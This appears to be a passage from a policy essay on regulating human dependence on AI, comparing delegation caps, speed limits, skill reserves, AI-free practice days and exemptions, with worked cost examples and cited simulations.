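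Legislators could also require whoever wants to loosen a limit to prove that doing so is safe. The proof cannot rest only on years without trouble, as the Federal Reserve's case partly did in 1996, because a slowly growing risk also produces years without trouble. For AI, regulators could ask for the results of tests in which staff work without it. But some evidence appears only after a limit is loosened. If no hospital may exceed a cap, nobody can find out whether staff in hospitals above it keep their skills. Regulators would have to allow trials in a few hospitals, which would then have a reason to lobby for the trials to continue.

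Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, instead proposes constitutionally guaranteed budgets for institutions that work on slow risks. Governments could not divert this money in a crisis and could change the budgets only by a supermajority vote. Sahoo argues that ordinary safeguards, such as a right to contest AI decisions, fail because they need skilled people, who disappear as AI takes over. In Sahoo's simulation, those safeguards only delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observed institutions.

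Sahoo identifies wastefulness as the drawback of protected budgets, since the money stays where it is even when it is needed more for an emergency. A guaranteed budget also protects spending rather than results, so an agency could keep its budget and still let its staff delegate their thinking to AI. If the law fixes the amount in dollars and costs rise by 3% a year, the budget loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years without any vote to cut it.

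A supermajority rule can protect a limit as well as a budget. If loosening took two-thirds of a 100-member legislature and tightening took a simple majority, 34 members could block any loosening, even of a harmful limit that the other 66 wanted to loosen. Such a rule would not have saved the American separation of commercial and investment banking. The 1999 repeal passed the Senate by 90 votes to 8 and the House by 362 to 57, and most of the erosion had come earlier, through regulators' decisions that Congress did not vote on. To have much effect, the rule would have to cover regulators' reinterpretations, but that would slow sensible corrections such as the 1993 test.

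Scheduled reviews offer a regular chance to correct mistakes, but they can be late. EU law required the Commission to review the macroprudential rules for banks by June 2022. The Commission published its review in January 2024, explaining that it had waited to assess the pandemic, the growth of non-banks and the American bank failures of 2023. If the law makes a limit lapse unless someone renews it, opponents can end the limit by delaying the review. If the limit instead stays until someone changes it, a delay keeps it in place even when it is wrong. Each review also gives firms another opportunity to lobby.

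How strong the safeguards should be depends on the harm they prevent. Suppose there is an even chance that a limit is mistaken, and that a mistaken limit costs $1 billion a year. A safeguard that keeps the limit for ten extra years then has an expected cost of $5 billion. Suppose also that dropping a sound limit would do $100 billion of harm, and that the safeguard makes this ten percentage points less likely. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 billion, which is also $5 billion, so the safeguard breaks even. If people could undo most of the harm within a few years by retraining, the safeguard would cost more than it was worth. A supermajority requirement is much easier to justify when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as it might be if a government no longer needed people to run its police and army.

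## Five rules tested on the same rising path

When choosing a rule, regulators should also consider whether people can reverse a mistake. To compare the rules directly, suppose an employer handles 1,000 cases a day. Unless a rule prevents it, the employer's delegation rises from 10% by one percentage point a quarter for 60 quarters and then stays at 70%.

Two of the five rules make the employer keep a reserve of up to 20 people who regularly pass tests of their work without AI:

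- Under the countercyclical guide, the size of the reserve depends on how far delegation has risen above its trend.
- Under a level-based requirement, it depends on the delegation share itself. The reserve starts when the share passes 20%, grows in a straight line and reaches 20 people at 50%.

The other three restrict delegation directly:

- A practice minimum makes staff work without AI one day in five.
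- A fixed cap stops delegation at 30%.
- A speed limit lets delegation rise by no more than half a point a quarter.

The table gives the delegation share and any reserve under each rule. The calculations assume that a reserve does not slow delegation, because raising the countercyclical buffer barely slowed lending in Europe.

| Rule | Quarter 20 | Quarter 40 | Quarter 60 | Quarter 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
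| No rule | 30% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Countercyclical guide | 30%, reserve of 20 | 50%, reserve of 20 | 70%, reserve of 11 | 70%, no reserve |
| Level-based requirement | 30%, reserve of 7 | 50%, reserve of 20 | 70%, reserve of 20 | 70%, reserve of 20 |
| One AI-free day in five | 24% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Cap at 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Speed limit | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

The cap binds from quarter 20. Under the speed limit, delegation still reaches 70%, but not until quarter 120, 15 years later than without a rule.

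The level-based requirement rises more slowly than the guide at first, but it does not loosen when growth in delegation slows. It also works at any pace of growth. If delegation rose by one point a year, the guide would never require more than two people, but the level-based rule would still require 20 once the share reached 50%. The employer could reduce that number only by delegating less. At a share of 40%, for example, it would need 13 people.

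European banking authorities similarly distinguish easing from release. In the ECB/ESRB survey, they said they would lower the countercyclical buffer if risk fell gradually, but would take it below its neutral rate only under stress. A level-based AI rule could also ease slowly as people took work back, and drop sharply only in an emergency. The rule's main weakness is that its 20% and 50% thresholds are arbitrary.

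To compare costs, suppose each point of delegation saves the employer $10,000 a quarter, and each person in the reserve costs $5,000 a quarter in tests and practice.

| Rule | Cost by quarter 80 | Cost per quarter after that |
|---|---|---|
| Level-based requirement | $5.6 million | $100,000 |
| One AI-free day in five | $7.7 million | $140,000 |
| Speed limit | $14.1 million | Just under $200,000, falling to zero by quarter 120 |
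| Cap at 30% | $16.2 million | $400,000 |

The speed limit costs $18 million in total. The cap has cost more than that by quarter 85, and its cost keeps rising for as long as it lasts.

### Which rule suits which kind of dependence

If dependence is a reversible trend, people can take work back with ordinary practice whenever AI gets worse or more expensive. The level-based reserve does best in this case because it covers the period in which other staff get back into practice and costs less than any of the direct restrictions. A regulator who wrongly chose the cap would give up $16.2 million by quarter 80 to prevent a harm that people could have reversed.

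Rules that act early work better when dependence can settle at either of two levels. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, the 30% cap keeps a person as skilled as the AI from losing skill when the AI's skill is 0.5, but not when it reaches 0.8.

A speed limit on delegation can help people who are still learning. Suppose a trainee with a skill of 0.3 delegates 20% of the work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Under Huang and Vishnoi's default settings, the trainee's skill rises to about 0.40, then declines towards zero because delegation climbs too quickly. If a rule limits the increase in delegation to two percentage points per unit of time, about a sixth of the initial pace without the rule, the trainee overtakes the AI after 3.4 units while delegating 26%, and then chooses to delegate less.

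The limit should apply only to increases in AI use. Huang and Vishnoi show that reacting quickly to results harms people who are less skilled than the AI, because they hand over work sooner, but helps people who are more skilled, because they stop using it sooner. A limit that also slowed decreases would hurt the more skilled group.

The trainee recovers only because the AI is not much more skilled. Someone who always delegates at least 20% of the work cannot exceed a skill of about 0.67, so with an AI at 0.8 the speed limit would only delay the decline. A regulator who mistook this dependence for a reversible trend would wait for signs of trouble, and by then only a long, compulsory return to practice would restore the skill.

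If dependence can never decrease, the cap and, to a lesser extent, the practice minimum change the final delegation share, while the reserves and the speed limit do not. The countercyclical guide is the worst choice because people who leave the reserve after quarter 40 can never be replaced.

An unnecessary cap here loses the regulator $400,000 a quarter, and the regulator can lift it the next quarter. But if the regulator permits harmful dependence, no amount of money can end it.

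Regulators will probably have to choose without knowing which case they face. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove a loss is permanent. Showing that it is permanent requires explaining why every realistic way back has closed. They add that delegation alone is not evidence of permanent loss, since people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

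### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, starting with whether to develop natural areas. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that it can be better to hold back from an irreversible step, even one that looks worthwhile on average, if people will know more later. Henry published the same result that year.

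Suppose a government agency can hand all its decisions on benefit claims to AI now or wait five years. Automating now saves $10 million in the first five years. After that, there is a three-in-four chance that the system works well and brings a further $30 million, and a one-in-four chance that it does $60 million of harm, which nobody can stop because the staff who knew the work have left. In five years the agency will know whether the system works well.

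| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Automate now, with no way back | $10m + ¾ × $30m − ¼ × $60m = $17.5m |
| Wait, then automate only if it is safe | ¾ × $30m = $22.5m |
| Wait, learn nothing, then automate | ¾ × $30m − ¼ × $60m = $7.5m |
| Automate now, and reverse it if it is harmful | $10m + ¾ × $30m = $32.5m |

Waiting is worth $5 million more than automating now because it lets the agency avoid the bad outcome, even though automating now has a positive expected value and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the agency would learn nothing by waiting, or could reverse the decision, it should automate now. In general, waiting is better if the saving it gives up ($10 million here) is smaller than the chance of harm times the size of the harm (¼ × $60 million, or $15 million).

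Investors face the same choice. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares it to a financial option, the right but not the obligation to buy something at a set price. In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, so the freedom to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the investor should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the risk. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck developed this reasoning into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book.

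Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the step. A delegation share can be partial, and its benefits may not be proportional to its size. Later economists found cases like this where the prospect of learning more should make people commit more now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such cases are unusual and that the original result holds widely.

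### Learning by trying

Waiting is valuable in the example because the agency learns whether the system is safe without using it. If the agency could learn this only by using the system, waiting would be worth $7.5 million and a pilot would be the best choice. If automating a tenth of its offices revealed whether the system was safe, the expected value would be $22 million ($1 million of early savings, plus $22.5 million, minus $1.5 million for a one-in-four chance of $6 million of harm).

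*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models this choice for companies. A firm that deploys AI now spends money it cannot recover and may capture only part of later improvements. One that waits keeps its options open but does not learn how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot provides that knowledge at a limited cost. Firms may therefore hold back even without a rule, which would make a speed limit less costly than the table suggests. The paper also notes that a small first step is a real option only if the firm still has a decision to make later, so a pilot that managers would never cancel amounts to a slow deployment.

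A pilot would reveal errors and lost skills in the offices that used AI, but it could not test the main claim of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, because a government that has automated a tenth of its offices still depends on the staff in the rest.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who can learn both by letting a technology grow and by letting time pass. A firm chooses how fast to expand the technology, and nobody can reverse the expansion. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society from success or suffer less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from a ceiling that rises over time and responds to new evidence. A firm that stays below the ceiling does so in case bad news arrives, and its caution also protects society, so the regulator has no reason to hurry it.

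The regulator would also have no reason to abandon this ceiling later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this is not true of any other rule with an equally good guarantee. However, they assume that the regulator always acts in society's interest, so their proof does not cover the lobbying that has loosened bank rules.

Unlike a fixed limit of half a point a quarter, their ceiling can stop rising after bad news, and it lets a firm that has fallen behind catch up all at once. If the ceiling were 30% in quarter 40, an employer at 15% could double its delegation in a single quarter. In their model this does no damage, because harm depends only on how widely people use the technology. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a sudden jump could push a trainee over the boundary, so a rule to protect skill should limit each employer's increase as well as the overall level.

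### When waiting costs more

By waiting, the agency also permanently loses the $10 million it would have saved in the first five years. If the claims concern medical care, some patients will have missed treatment that a faster system would have approved in time. If the early saving were $16 million, automating at once would be the better choice despite the risk.

Regulation can also be hard to undo. Suppose a law makes the agency wait by banning automation, and there is a one-in-three chance that the ban remains after AI has proved safe. Waiting is then worth $15 million (two-thirds of $22.5 million), less than the $17.5 million from automating now. Automating now is worth more whenever the chance of a permanent ban exceeds about 22%.

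Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that these two kinds of irreversibility have opposite effects on when to regulate. Lasting environmental damage is a reason to regulate early. But regulation also makes firms spend money they cannot get back, for instance on equipment to clean power station smoke, which is a reason to wait for better information. In his basic model, a regulator can end pollution at a one-off cost, while the harm done by each unit of pollution changes at random. If that harm typically moves by 20% a year with no trend, and the interest rate is 4%, his formula implies that the regulator should wait until the harm is twice as large as an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. The economist Charles Sims writes that the economic irreversibility is often the larger.

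These results only partly apply to AI. In Pindyck's basic model, an extra unit of pollution does the same harm however much there already is, so nothing suddenly gets worse during a delay. If dependence on AI has a boundary like the one in Huang and Vishnoi's model, that would be a reason to act sooner.

The cost of a cap on AI also depends on when regulators impose it. In quarter 20 the employer still has the staff who do the work, so complying mostly means keeping them. Under the same cap in quarter 60, the employer would have to recruit and train people to take back 40% of its work. The irreversible cost is therefore much smaller early on, which weakens the usual argument for waiting.

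### A long AI outage

Suppose all AI services fail for several weeks in quarter 80. Each person in the reserve can handle 10 cases a day, and the other staff are already busy.

| Rule | Cases a day that nobody can handle |
|---|---|
| Countercyclical guide | 700 |
| Level-based requirement | 500 |
| Speed limit | 500 |
| Cap at 30% | 300 |

The speed limit and the level-based reserve do equally well in quarter 80, but by quarter 120 the speed limit no longer helps. The practice minimum is harder to compare because it adds no staff. The employer would have to postpone much of its work, though its staff would know from their weekly AI-free days which cases could wait.

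In such an outage, the regulator could let the employer put the whole reserve to work and suspend its tests. It could also relax deadlines and lift any limit on relying on one provider, so that customers of a failed provider could move to one that still worked. Lifting a cap on delegation would not help, since there would be no AI to delegate to.

The reserve also has to be able to work without the failed systems. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together if they share communications or infrastructure. For example, twenty trained people cannot help if the case files are stored with the failed provider.

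### Simulated AI failures

Park and colleagues simulated repeated failures of an AI with a capability of 0.9. At each step there was a fixed chance that all 100 simulated people would lose access to AI and have to do everything themselves until the next step.

| Chance of failure at each step | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.127 |
| 5% | 0.160 |
| 12% | 0.208 |
| 20% | 0.278 |
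| 25% | 0.346 |

Capability was 2.7 times as high when AI failed a quarter of the time as when it never failed. When Park and colleagues also varied how fast people forget and how many tasks AI can do, a 20% failure rate raised capability by a factor of 1.2 to 11.

The factor of 2.7, like the 92% gain from AI-free days, is large mainly because the starting figure is so small. Even the highest value in the table is below the resilience threshold of 0.5. The simulation also measures only skill, not the damage that such frequent failures would cause.

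The failures were short and random, so the results do not show that one long outage would help. Under Park and colleagues' learning equation and baseline learning rate, a person with a capability of 0.127 would need about 37 steps without AI to reach 0.5, in a simulation of only 200 steps.

Park and colleagues suggest holding planned exercises without AI, like fire drills. In their simulations, one AI-free day in five preserved nearly as much skill as frequent failures did. Employers can also stagger drills between teams so that services continue, which they can't do with a real outage.

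### Emergencies in which people want more AI

In an epidemic, a hospital whose AI systems are running normally may want to give them as much work as it can. Regulators could then lift the cap or the speed limit, suspend AI-free days, or let the hospital move its reserve to the busiest wards. But under the countercyclical guide, regulators would have nothing to release by quarter 80.

Lifting a cap may help less than expected, because a hospital that has kept delegation at 30% for years may lack the systems and experience to go much higher quickly. Pilots would help too, if regulators allowed a few departments to exceed the cap in normal times.

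Exemptions can outlast emergencies because they can erode the skills of the people who use them. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, with forgetting twice as fast as learning, the skill of someone who delegates 30% of their work settles at 0.54. If an exemption lets that person delegate 70% to a better AI for two units of time, their skill falls to 0.34. When the 30% cap returns, their skill takes more than five units to recover even to 0.50. In the meantime the hospital performs worse without the exemption than it did before the emergency, so its managers have a stronger case for extending the exemption than they had for requesting it.

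An exemption can also last because people like it. In March 2020 the US government let Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, pay for video appointments with patients at home across the country. The official emergency ended in May 2023, and Congress has since extended the permission several times. The extensions may well be right, since many patients find video appointments convenient. So an exemption's survival is not evidence that regulators have failed.

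Regulators could make exemptions easier to end by setting an expiry date when they grant them and requiring a new decision for any extension. They could also exempt only named tasks and keep some staff working without AI who can retrain the others. Very short exemptions may not be useful. Euro area banks lent more in the pandemic only when they expected capital relief to last, and a hospital may not bother to set up new systems for a permission that ends in a month. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, experienced doctors' results barely changed over about five months, which suggests that exemptions of a few months would carry little risk for experienced staff. There is no comparable evidence for exemptions that last for years.
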